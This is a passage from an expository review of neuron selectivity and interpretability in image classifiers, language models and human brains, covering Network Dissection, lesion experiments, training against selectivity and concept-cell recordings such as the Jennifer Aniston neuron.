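Another objection is that the standard is too strict, and there is good evidence that this is true of perfect precision. Training made output unit 11 in fc8 a goldfinch detector, and AlexNet had classified every photograph in the sample correctly. Yet only 8.4 percent of the goldfinch photographs activated the unit more than every non-goldfinch photograph did, according to Gale and colleagues in 2019. After the softmax, the figure was 95.2 percent. The figures differ because AlexNet chooses "goldfinch"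 when unit 11 is more active than the other 999 output units, not when it passes a fixed threshold. If an output unit can detect its class without a threshold that cleanly separates that class from the others, there is less reason to require such a threshold of a hidden unit.

The activation can also serve as evidence that a photograph shows a Monarch. The odds for a random photograph in the sample are about 1 to 580. An activation above the best threshold raises them to roughly 1 to 74, and one among the 60 highest raises them to 59 to 1. If four units each provided the weaker evidence and their errors were independent, a photograph that activated all four would be more than six times as likely to show a Monarch as anything else. Real units probably don't make independent errors, but the example shows how a network could recognize butterflies reliably by combining several unreliable units.

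Gale and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds if an object detector has to identify an ImageNet category by itself. They found nothing like the localist letter units of the recurrent short-term memory network. They left out about a third of the units in fc6 and almost half of those in fc7. Because they chose the units at random, they could have missed a few exceptional ones but are very unlikely to have missed a common type. Their results don't rule out hidden units that provide strong evidence for a particular object, as unit 1199 does when it is highly active.

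Zhou and colleagues had also looked beyond the top 60. They used some units to mark where objects were in a separate set of 8,220 fully labelled images, measured precision and recall, and considered the performance of many units very high. They also noted that each of the six lamp units preferred a particular type of lamp. Such a unit would have low recall for lamps as a whole, but this would not be a fault if the other five units responded to the remaining lamps.

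### Network Dissection and the "bus" units

Asking people to label every unit is slow. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the task with a collection of images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. The method treats each convolutional unit as a device for colouring in a concept:

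1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image.
2. Set a threshold that only the highest 0.5 percent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image, and mark the regions above the threshold.
4. Compare these regions with the pixels labelled with each concept.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one, with each count summed over the images. A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

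This is a lenient standard. If a unit's active regions and the labelled buses cover equal areas, only 8 percent of each has to overlap the other to reach an IoU of 0.04. The cut-off is low partly because the method marks so little of each image. A concept that covered 10 percent of the total area could score no more than 0.05, even if every marked pixel belonged to it.

The same formula can be applied to whole photographs instead of pixels. At the top-60 threshold, unit 1199 would have an IoU for Monarchs of 59/1,242, or 0.048, which would be high enough for it to count as a detector.

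Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks, and they found that changing the cut-off altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) extended the work to more networks. Gale and colleagues tested how well several units that Network Dissection had labelled as detectors, including "bus" units, identified whole images. These units came from two deeper networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and again had low hit rates and high false-alarm rates. This is not surprising, since a unit can mark parts of some buses well enough to pass the IoU test without distinguishing images with a bus from images without one.

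Network Dissection also produced some of the best evidence that individual units are meaningful. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes and replaced them with 256 random mixtures, each a weighted sum of all the original units. They chose the weights so that the change was a rotation, which the next layer can undo exactly. The rotated layer therefore contains the same information and supports the same classifications, but its units detected 80 percent fewer distinct concepts. If a lenient cut-off alone had produced the matches between units and concepts, the random mixtures should have matched about as many concepts. Training must have aligned concepts with individual units to some extent, even if none of the units is a good detector.

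### Images generated to excite a unit

The methods described so far depend on which images the researcher has. Activation maximization instead searches for an image x that makes a unit as active as possible:

x* = argmax φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the activation of the chosen unit. Adjusting the pixels directly usually produces noise that people can't interpret, even if it excites the unit strongly. Gale and colleagues therefore used a second network that generates realistic images, and adjusted the 4,096 numbers that control it. They made 100 images for each unit and arranged them in a grid.

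In the 2019 version of the study, 333 people looked at the grids and said whether they could see a repeated object, animal or place. If they could, they named it. Each grid received about five judgements.

| | conv5 | fc6 | fc8 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grids | 256 | 2,048 | 995 |
| Judgements that found something repeated | 22% | 21% | 71% |
| Units for which at least 80% of people found something | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
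| Of these, units whose name matched the category with the highest recall at perfect precision | 34% | 23% | 95% |

Fewer than 5 percent of the hidden units were consistently interpretable, and even these were not very selective. For most of them, recall at perfect precision was far below 1 percent. The images for one fc6 unit looked like green peppers or apples, and the unit did respond most selectively to Granny Smith apples. Usually, though, the name people gave to a hidden unit's images did not match the category for which the unit was most selective.

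Bau and colleagues found a higher proportion of interpretable units, 194 of 256 in conv5, but they used a different test. Their raters saw real photographs with the relevant patches highlighted, and judged whether a given phrase, which could refer to a colour, texture or part, described most of them. Gale and colleagues showed generated images without highlighting and asked only about objects, animals and places, so a unit for stripes would have counted as uninterpretable. The network Bau and colleagues studied had also been trained on scenes rather than objects. Of its 194 interpretable units, 114 had labels for objects, so the difference in the question can't explain the whole gap.

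### Recent measures of interpretability

More recent work has also found that the measures disagree. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) applied four standard measures of face selectivity to a version of VGG-16 trained to recognize both faces and objects. One measure, which requires a unit to respond about twice as strongly to faces as to other things, labelled up to 20 percent of the units face-selective. None of the other three labelled more than 3 percent. When Lado and Dobs combined each filter's activations over all positions, a different measure gave the highest share, 35 percent. Still, classifiers using 96 filters identified individual faces about equally well, whichever measure had selected the filters.

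*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures of how well a concept describes a unit. Each test compared a correct concept with an altered version of it. The missing-labels test removed half of the concept's labels at random, and the extra-labels test labelled random additional inputs until the number of labelled inputs had doubled. A good measure should score the correct concept higher than either altered version. Only five measures passed both: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the failures involved rare concepts.

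Two of the measures applied to unit 1199 fail a test. Precision fails the extra-labels test, because labeling another 1,241 random photographs as Monarchs would still leave at least 59 "Monarchs" in the top 60. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this measure recall, because they treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity rather than the reverse.) Informedness fails the missing-labels test, as does the measure it rescales. If half of the Monarchs lost their labels at random, recall would stay about the same and the few hundred new false alarms would add little to the 86,000 existing ones, so the score would fall by less than 0.001.

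The F1 score combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For unit 1199 it is 0.09 at the top-60 threshold, 0.14 at the top-100 threshold and about 0.03 at the threshold with the best informedness. A threshold in between may give a higher value, but all three values support Gale and colleagues' view that "Monarch butterfly" is a poor description of the unit's overall behaviour.

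Labelling enough images to calculate such scores is expensive, which is partly why researchers still rely on the strongest activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduced the estimated cost of a large human study from $108,000 to $720, which made it affordable to compare five methods of describing vision neurons. Linear Explanations performed best.

Other researchers calculate interpretability without asking people about each unit. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a score for how consistently a neuron responds to one kind of thing. The highest-scoring neurons responded to close-ups of koalas or to hockey, and the scores agreed well with 71 people's judgements of how similar the strongly activating images were. Unit 1199 would presumably score highly too, because its strongest images are almost all Monarchs. *Mechanistic understanding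 and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also checked computed measures against people's judgements, and found large differences between common networks. Dropout made concepts clearer but more redundant, which fits the duplicate local codes that appeared with heavy dropout in networks trained on artificial classes.

Human tests also have problems. In a common design, people see images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for one network and 53.6 percent for another, probably because the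 weakly activating examples helped them rule out an answer. Adjusting for these baselines reversed the ranking of the two networks.

Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two answers with a clicking task. Participants saw a generated image and nine strongly activating photographs with the active regions marked, then clicked where they expected the same activity in a new image. A score of 50 corresponds to chance. The team tested vision transformers, a more recent type of network. Because individual neurons are often polysemantic, they instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a few active features out of thousands.

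| Model | How it was trained | Click score | Confidence when describing features (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 3.68 |

The four newer general-purpose models scored lower than ViT-B, an older model of the same size. Higher accuracy on visual tasks was not associated with higher interpretability, but with only six models compared, a moderate relationship could easily have been missed. Features that were active in small, well-defined regions were easier to understand. People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 had the lowest click score.

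This test is harder than the top-60 measure to pass with a few good examples, because Colin and colleagues chose features for their importance to the network's decision about a particular image rather than for how strongly they responded to it. But participants only located activity that was present, so a feature would lose no points for being inactive on many images of the same object, as unit 1199 was on 72 Monarchs.

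## Removing selective units and training against selectivity

A recording shows what a unit responds to, but not whether the network depends on it. Researchers can test this with a lesion: they remove the unit and see what the network can no longer do. When Bowers and colleagues removed the letter units from their short-term memory network, they found that some were necessary for recalling their letter. Removing others, including the most selective unit, made no difference.

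Lesions of image classifiers gave similarly mixed results and started a dispute about whether selective units matter. The dispute is hard to settle partly because other units can compensate for a missing one. To get around this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the selectivity of whole networks during training.

### Lesions of the letter units

Bowers and colleagues removed each of the 33 units with a selectivity score beyond 0.1, one at a time. After each removal, they presented all 1,000 words individually and counted how many the network still recalled. If the network needs unit 18 to represent K, removing that unit should make it fail on the 100 words with a K and on none of the other 900.

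For the 29 ON units, the second part of this prediction was almost exactly right. Whichever unit was missing, the network recalled 99 or 100 percent of the words without that unit's letter. The first part was right for only 25 percent of the words on average, and the units differed enormously:

| Unit | Letter | Selectivity | Failures on words with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | i | 0.99 | 0% |
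| 56 | x | 0.86 | 0% |
| 170 | ea | 0.86 | 16% |
| 200 | v | 0.75 | 0% |
| 18 | k | 0.73 | 33% |
| 121 | r | 0.64 | 45% |
| 152 | i | 0.42 | 100% |
| 66 | w | 0.38 | 74% |
| 183 | f | 0.36 | 81% |
| 35 | v | 0.29 | 0% |
| 174 | y | 0.18 | 69% |

Without unit 152, the network could not recall any word containing an i. It recalled all of those words without unit 155, even though unit 155 separated them from the other words far more cleanly. Removing the 14 ON units with selectivity scores of 0.5 or more caused 16 percent of the predicted failures on average, compared with 33 percent for the 15 less selective ON units. With so few units, that difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the network depended more on its more selective units.

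The intact recall of other words is weaker evidence of a specific role than it looks. As Bowers and colleagues point out, a network with a fully distributed code should also still work after losing one unit in 200. Removing a unit is also equivalent to fixing its output at 0, which changes very little for words where its output was already near 0. The failures are more informative, because almost all of them involved the letter predicted from the recordings.

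### Units for anything but one letter

There are two ways to interpret the four OFF units. Unit 122, for example, might signal o by switching off, in which case removing it should impair words with an o. Or it might be an "anything but o" unit, part of a distributed code for everything else, and removing it should then impair all words without an o.

Without unit 122, the network recalled the words with an o and failed on all 900 others. Without unit 92, which switches off for v, it failed on 97 percent of the words without a v. These two lesions did more damage than any lesion of an ON unit. Removing either of the other two OFF units did little damage, with failure rates of 4 and 6 percent on the words without that unit's letter. Bowers and colleagues concluded that it is probably best not to count OFF units as localist.

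The lesions can't quite establish this, because they always fix a unit's output at the same end of its range. An ON unit and its mirror-image OFF unit can give the next layer the same information, so two networks that differ only in which of these units they have can treat every word identically. Removing the unit, however, has opposite effects in the two networks. Removing the ON unit gives the output units the signal they would normally get for a word with no o, so words with an o suffer, whereas removing the OFF unit gives them the signal for a word with an o, so words without one suffer. To test whether the network uses the off state as a signal for o, one would have to hold the unit on and see whether words with an o fail.

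### How redundancy hides what a unit does

Bowers and colleagues suggest that the network still worked without unit 155 because unit 152 also coded i. Suppose, for example, that the output unit for a letter has a bias of −3 and receives 4 from each of two hidden units whenever the letter is present. Its net input is 5 with both hidden units intact, 1 with either one missing and −3 with both missing. If the net input has to be above 0, single lesions make each hidden unit look unnecessary, even though the network needs at least one of them.

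The two ON units for v fit this pattern, since the network could lose either without failing on any word. The units for i do not, because the network failed on every word containing i when unit 152 was removed, even though unit 155 still provided a nearly perfect signal for i. The rest of the network must have relied much more on unit 152 than on unit 155, at least for single words. Unit 155 might matter when the network has to hold a whole list, but Bowers and colleagues ran their lesion tests only on single words.

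Removing any one of eight ON units caused no failures. Four of these units (for j, n, x and z) were the only localist units for their letters, so a second unit for the same letter can't explain why those lesions had no effect. Bowers and colleagues think the network probably had a distributed code for x in addition to unit 56. This is plausible given how many unselective units were active for every word, but single lesions can't confirm it. Testing every pair of the 200 units would take 19,900 lesions, and every group of three about 1.3 million.

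Redundancy also affects what the results mean for theories of the brain. Bowers and colleagues stress that no supporter of grandmother cells expects the loss of one neuron to erase a word, because a brain that loses cells would need several copies of each code. They think the damage in their network was greater than any plausible theory of this kind would predict. But if the theory also allows for lesions with no effect, the eight harmless lesions don't count against it, and single lesions can support the theory but not refute it.

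### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether selective units are more important than others to a network's overall performance. They used three networks with rectified linear units:

- a network with two hidden layers that recognizes handwritten digits
- an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes
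- a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet

They calculated each unit's CCMAS score for its best class, then fixed the unit's output at 0 and measured how much worse the network did on new images. In the convolutional networks, they fixed each filter's output at 0 at every position in the image.

In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had little effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Almost all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In later layers, where units are more selective, there was no relationship. Martin's explanation is that units in early layers detect simple features such as edges, which are useful for many classes, so a unit with low class selectivity can still be important to the whole network.

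Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that generalize badly depend more on individual units. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on the correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that generalized best were more robust to unit removal than the five that generalized worst. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to unit removal and their units less selective.

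Based on this, Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying such units or generating images to excite them "may be misleading". They added that they had measured selectivity only for classes. A unit that detects wheels would respond to cars, trucks and buses, so it could score low on class selectivity even if it were highly selective for wheels.

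The size of a lesion effect also depends partly on the fixed value that replaces the unit's activation. When Morcos and colleagues set units to their average activation instead of 0, the damage was greater, although the average might seem the more neutral replacement.

### Damage to particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that most of the damage does not show up in overall accuracy. Their clearest example is unit 115 in the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. The images that activate it most strongly show beds. When they removed it, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

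When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers it by only 0.06 points. In the worst case that Zhou and colleagues describe, removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, which would lower overall accuracy by 0.14 points if nothing else changed. For more than half the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

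Picking out the worst of 365 classes could make any lesion look specific, since some class will do badly by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues applied the same kind of random rotation as in Network Dissection and removed one mixture of units at a time. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed a real unit. The damaged classes also made sense, since the waterfall lesion impaired recognition of fountains and hot springs too, and removing a wheel-selective unit impaired classes in which wheels are important.

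Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective unit does less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it does more damage to accuracy on the worst-hit class. The two groups' results are therefore compatible, because a unit that contributes to only a few of the 365 classes can be essential for recognizing bedrooms and still have almost no effect on average accuracy.

No class depended entirely on one unit. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy on a given class. Averaged over the classes, accuracy fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 points after ten, while removing random units had almost no effect. Each class thus seems to rely on a small group of units within the layer, which fits a partly distributed code better than a single detector for each class.

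The reply does not show that removing a unit most harms the class for which the unit is most selective. Zhou and colleagues compared a unit's highest selectivity score with its largest drop in accuracy on any class, but the two could belong to different classes. They also trained a classifier to predict the worst-hit class from a unit's selectivity for every class. It was wrong for most units in networks it had not seen, though its 38 percent accuracy was far better than random guessing among 365 classes.

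Martin tested whether removing a unit does the most harm to the class for which the unit is most selective, using a small CIFAR-10 network with 704 units and 76 percent accuracy. For only 19 percent of the units, the class with the highest CCMAS score was also the class most harmed by the removal, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. The most damaging removal reduced the number of deer that the network recognized by 77 percent, although the unit was most selective for horses by every measure. The unit was not specialized for deer either, since removing it also lowered overall accuracy by 15 percent.

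Other units in Martin's network show that a highly selective unit may not be necessary for recognition. Two of them looked like car detectors in recordings, but removing them had different results. Removing the unit with the highest informedness, 0.72 for cars, had no significant effect. Removing the unit with the highest precision, for which 97 of the top 100 photographs showed cars, reduced the number of cars recognized by 15 percent.

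Martin suggests that fewer units were specialized in his network than in AlexNet because his had more units per class, which makes it easier for others to fill in for a missing one. His network had about 70 units for each class, whereas AlexNet has about 26 for each of the 365 places. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* also uses redundancy to explain why lesions affect classes unevenly. In a network that classified handwritten digits, removing random groups of units impaired recognition of 7 much more than of 3, although the two digits were equally easy to separate in the input. One possible reason is that the network had more spare copies of its code for 3.

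### Changing selectivity during training

Leavitt and Morcos argued that lesions can't show whether a network has to develop selective units to perform well. A lesion removes a unit from a network that developed with it in place, so the resulting damage shows only how much that particular network relies on the unit. They therefore trained networks with a direct incentive for more or less selective units.

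Their selectivity index, SI, was the CCMAS score for a unit's best class, with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. They averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer, whose units have to be selective. They then added this average, written SI̅ below, to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −Σ y_c log(ŷ_c) − α SI̅

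The first term is the usual classification loss. For each class c, y_c is 1 if the image belongs to that class and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_c is the probability that the network assigns to it. This term is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Training rewards selectivity when α is positive and penalizes it when α is negative, and the size of α sets how strongly.

With α at −1, for instance, lowering the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13. Increasing the probability of the correct class by about 14 percent would reduce the loss by the same amount, so the penalty trades off against accuracy but doesn't outweigh it.

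Leavitt and Morcos trained three convolutional networks, with 20 runs for each setting. ResNet18 learned Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 learned CIFAR-10:

| Network | Usual SI | Accuracy with less selectivity | Accuracy with more selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | up from 51.6% to 53.6% at an SI of 0.22; no different from usual at 0.12 | down to about 25% at α = 5 |
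| ResNet20 | 0.22 | unchanged at about 0.09; about 2% lower at about 0.01 | 5% lower at α = 0.7 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.5% lower at about 0.07; about 1% lower at 0.03 | lower even at α = 0.1, the smallest value tested |

All three networks could lose most of their class selectivity with little loss of accuracy, and ResNet18 became more accurate with less selectivity. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network. Adding a second goal to training can't alone explain this drop, since in ResNet18 penalizing selectivity improved accuracy at strengths where rewarding it reduced accuracy.

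When training rewarded selectivity, many units in ResNet20 stopped responding to any input, which alone could have explained the loss of accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with an activation function that prevents such dead units, and accuracy still fell. Most units also remained active for over 80 percent of the images when accuracy had already dropped by 5 percent.

In a penalized network, selectivity might also just move from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for the most selective weighted combinations of units. As the penalty increased, even these became less selective on average, so the selectivity had not just moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum selectivity hardly changed, so some combinations of units there were still highly selective for classes even though the individual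 units had become less selective.

A network could also lower its index without losing its class detectors, because a unit can score close to 0 and still separate a class perfectly, as in one of the artificial cases Gale and colleagues constructed. Leavitt and Morcos couldn't use many of the alternative measures, because training works by following smooth changes in a measure as the weights change. They checked the precision of each unit's strongest responses afterwards, and it fell along with the index. This makes it unlikely that the networks had kept class detectors that the index missed.

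The experiment avoids the problem of redundancy because it affects every unit at once, leaving no selective copies to take over. It is good evidence that these networks can classify images with much less class selectivity than they normally develop. But it doesn't show that an ordinary network doesn't use its selective units. The AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues tested did rely on its bed unit to recognize bedrooms, even if a different training procedure might have produced an equally accurate network without one.

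The effect also depended on which layers were penalized. Penalizing only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and did little or no harm to ResNet20. Penalizing only the last three improved ResNet18 by less than half a point and made ResNet20 worse. Selectivity for whole classes therefore seems least necessary in the early layers, which detect simple features. Leavitt and Morcos tested only image classifiers and only selectivity for classes, so a network might still need units that are selective for edges, textures or wheels.

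### Networks as a test bed for the tools of neuroscience

These experiments are nearly impossible in animals, so *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes using networks to find out which of neuroscience's methods work. Neuroscientists usually check that a method is mathematically sound and gives interesting results, but rarely check whether it leads to a correct account of how a system works. Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is often "indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

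Her test has several steps. The researcher applies the method to a trained network, derives a hypothesis about how the network works, and runs an experiment that could prove it wrong. She distinguishes four outcomes:

1. The method gives no interpretable result.
2. It gives an intuition too vague to act on.
3. It suggests a specific experiment.
4. The experiment confirms what the method suggested.

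The recordings of the letter units all reached at least the third level, because researchers could use each one to predict which words would fail after a lesion. Of units 152 and 155, only 152 reached the fourth level. A researcher could not have predicted this difference from their jitterplots. The second experiment is seldom feasible in a brain, so researchers there would probably have classified both units as detectors for i.

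Lindsay argues that a network doesn't have to work like a brain to test a method, provided it meets the method's assumptions. She is replying to the objection that a method could fail on artificial networks and still work on brains, which evolved and learn differently. She considers trained networks a better test than a simulated microprocessor, which others had proposed, because the networks share more basic properties with brains. If the method relies on a property that only brains have, its users should say what it is. She also regards it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, since researchers who know the answer can steer a method towards it.

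Lindsay cites single-cell selectivity as a tool that has already performed poorly, and concludes that it matters far less to performance than its prominence in neuroscience suggests. Morcos and his colleagues' work supports this for overall accuracy. The bed and waterfall units suggest a narrower conclusion, that selectivity is a poor guide to how much a unit matters overall but a somewhat better guide to what it matters for.

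### Lesions in recent networks

Some recent experiments have produced very specific effects. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a Sudoku-solving network with neurons that respond when only one digit can go in a particular cell. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, the researchers replaced the activation of the neuron or neurons for one cell with its average. The probability of the correct digit in that cell fell by 0.59, while the other cell's digit was barely affected. Because both cells were on the same board, general damage to the network can't explain the difference.

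Language models show the opposite pattern. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), silencing a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. A change of that size multiplies a probability by about 1.001. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends removing a direction instead of a unit. A direction d is a pattern of weights over all the units in a layer, scaled to length 1. To remove it from a set of activations h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

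h′ = h − (h · d)d

Ablating a feature's direction in activation space removes the feature in one step from every unit that carries it, so no copy along that direction remains to compensate. But the researcher has to find the right direction first, and a successful lesion shows that the network uses the feature, without showing that any one unit is necessary.

Removing many units together is another way to deal with redundancy. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that silencing 26 neurons specific to both classical music and jazz affected how an audio model classified genres, while silencing random neurons had no effect. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) tested "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in a separately trained model. Silencing all 2,672 of them in a small language model, about 7 percent of its neurons, worsened its predictions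 much more than silencing the same number of other neurons from the same layers.

Choosing such groups by how active they are can still pick out the wrong features. According to *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), the most active features in the late layers of a vision transformer are not the ones that drive the classification. Many of them have an inhibitory effect, even though activations in those layers represent the class better than earlier ones do. A researcher who recorded only activations would find the information about the class but could misjudge which features drive the classification.

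## A reading model and a microprocessor recorded as if they were brains

Researchers who record a unit in a brain or a trained network usually can't check their interpretation against a known answer, but they can in a system that people designed and fully understand. In two studies from 2017, recordings from such systems were misleading in opposite ways. Units in a reading model responded to about 50 words each, although each unit stood for only one. In a simulated computer chip, a few transistors responded selectively to the brightness of the picture on the screen, although their function wasn't directly related to it.

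The work on the reading model was a response to a dispute about neurons in human patients.

### Neurons that respond to one person

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded neurons in eight people with severe epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes deep in the patients' brains to find where their seizures started. Fine wires implanted with the electrodes picked up spikes from neurons in the medial temporal lobe, an area that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

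Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. In a later session, the team showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing whose picture had excited at least one unit. They showed each picture six times, in random order.

The recordings covered 993 units. About a third were single neurons and the rest were multi-units, whose signals mix the spikes of several neighbouring neurons. A response counted only if it contained at least two spikes and exceeded the unit's usual activity by five standard deviations. Of the 132 units that responded to any picture, 51 responded to very different pictures of the same person or thing. The subject was a person for 38 of these units, a building for six, an animal for five and a food for two.

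The most famous unit was in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures. It responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and hardly at all to anything else. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 1.00 for separating these photographs from the rest. This means that all seven produced a stronger response than every other picture, so the unit was localist for Aniston among those 87 pictures. (It did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt, which the team counted among the others.)

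A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. No shared shape or colour could explain these responses. A multi-unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient took for the same building.

Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025), some of the same researchers had already reported in 2000 that individual neurons fired for a whole category, such as faces or houses.

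Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each cell coded for just one person. Some units responded to two people, or to a person and an object, and the team could show only a tiny fraction of the things a patient knew. Pictures that made a cell respond also seemed too easy to find. If a cell responded to only one of the thousands of things a person can recognize, 90 or so pictures would rarely include the right one.

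A similar argument counts against the idea that only one neuron responds to Aniston. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* points out that if there were only one among billions, the chance of finding it would be minuscule. But there could still be many neurons that respond to Aniston and nobody else. The dispute is mainly about how many people each neuron responds to.

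### From 88 pictures to an estimate of 50 to 150 items

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues used 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients to estimate *a*, the fraction of all the things a patient knows that would excite such a neuron. They call *a* the sparseness, although it measures selectivity.

They treated each neuron as either responding to a picture or not. Suppose a neuron responds to r out of S pictures, and every value of a between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. The probability density of a is then

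f(a) = (S + 1) × C(S, r) × aʳ × (1 − a)ˢ⁻ʳ

where C(S, r) is the number of ways to choose r pictures from S. For a neuron that responds to one picture in 100, the most likely value of a is 1 percent and the average is about 2 percent. Even for a neuron that responds to none, the average is about 1 percent, because 100 pictures are too few to rule that out. If dozens of neurons ignore the same 100 pictures, however, a is probably much smaller. Waydo and colleagues therefore combined all the units from a session. They counted the units that responded to at least one picture and the pictures that excited at least one unit, and worked out which values of a would make those two counts likely.

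The estimate of a averaged 0.54 percent across sessions. If an adult recognizes between 10,000 and 30,000 different objects, a neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. A typical object would activate the same percentage of neurons, or about 5 million of the roughly one billion in the region.

The range of 50 to 150 reflects only the uncertainty about how many objects people know. The result also depends on how strong a response has to be and on whether one uses the mean of the distribution or its peak:

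| Threshold for a response | Value used | a | Items out of 10,000 | Items out of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations | peak | 0.23% | 23 | 69 |
| 5 standard deviations | mean | 0.54% | 54 | 162 |
| 3 standard deviations | peak | 0.70% | 70 | 210 |
| 3 standard deviations | mean | 1.2% | 120 | 360 |

None of these choices brings the number close to one. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. If each unit responded to only one item in 10,000, the expected number of responsive units per session would be at most 42 × 88/10,000, or about 0.4, but the observed average was 7.9.

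The exact value of a is less certain. If a were 0.54 percent, an average session should have had about 16 units responding to about 18 pictures, but it had about eight units responding to about 16 pictures. Waydo and colleagues thought their model agreed very well with the data, but this mismatch suggests that some units were much more selective than others. The calculation assumes that a is the same for every unit. The mismatch could also arise if several pictures in a session showed the same person.

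Waydo and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound because electrodes miss most of the silent neurons around them, and because the patients saw many familiar faces, which may excite more neurons than other pictures do. But some of the unresponsive units may have had nothing to do with recognizing objects, and leaving out half of them raised the estimate to 0.9 percent. The cells might also signal that an item is familiar or recent, rather than what it is. In that case, each might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of items that the patient's memory is tracking.

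### Recording a model that has a unit for every word

In *Comparing single-unit recordings taken from a localist model to single-cell recording data*, Gubian, Davis, Adelman and Bowers (2017) tested the inference that a cell that responds to 100 different things is probably not dedicated to one of them. They recorded units in the Spatial Coding Model, which Davis had published in 2010 to explain how people recognize written words. The model has a separate unit for each of about 30,000 words. These units are localist by design, unlike the letter units that the short-term memory network developed during training.

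Bowers reports that a word unit responded to about 50 words, under settings that let the model identify words correctly. The unit for DOG is most active for DOG, but words that look similar, such as LOG, FOG and JOG, also raise its activation above baseline.

Suppose the DOG unit has an activation of 0.9 for DOG, 0.3 for LOG and 0 for CAT. With a threshold of 0.2, it responds to both DOG and LOG, but with one of 0.5, it responds only to DOG. In a jitterplot, DOG would be a single dot on the right, separate from the other words, so the unit is still localist. Waydo and colleagues reduced each response to yes or no, which hides how much more strongly a unit responds to its best item than to the others.

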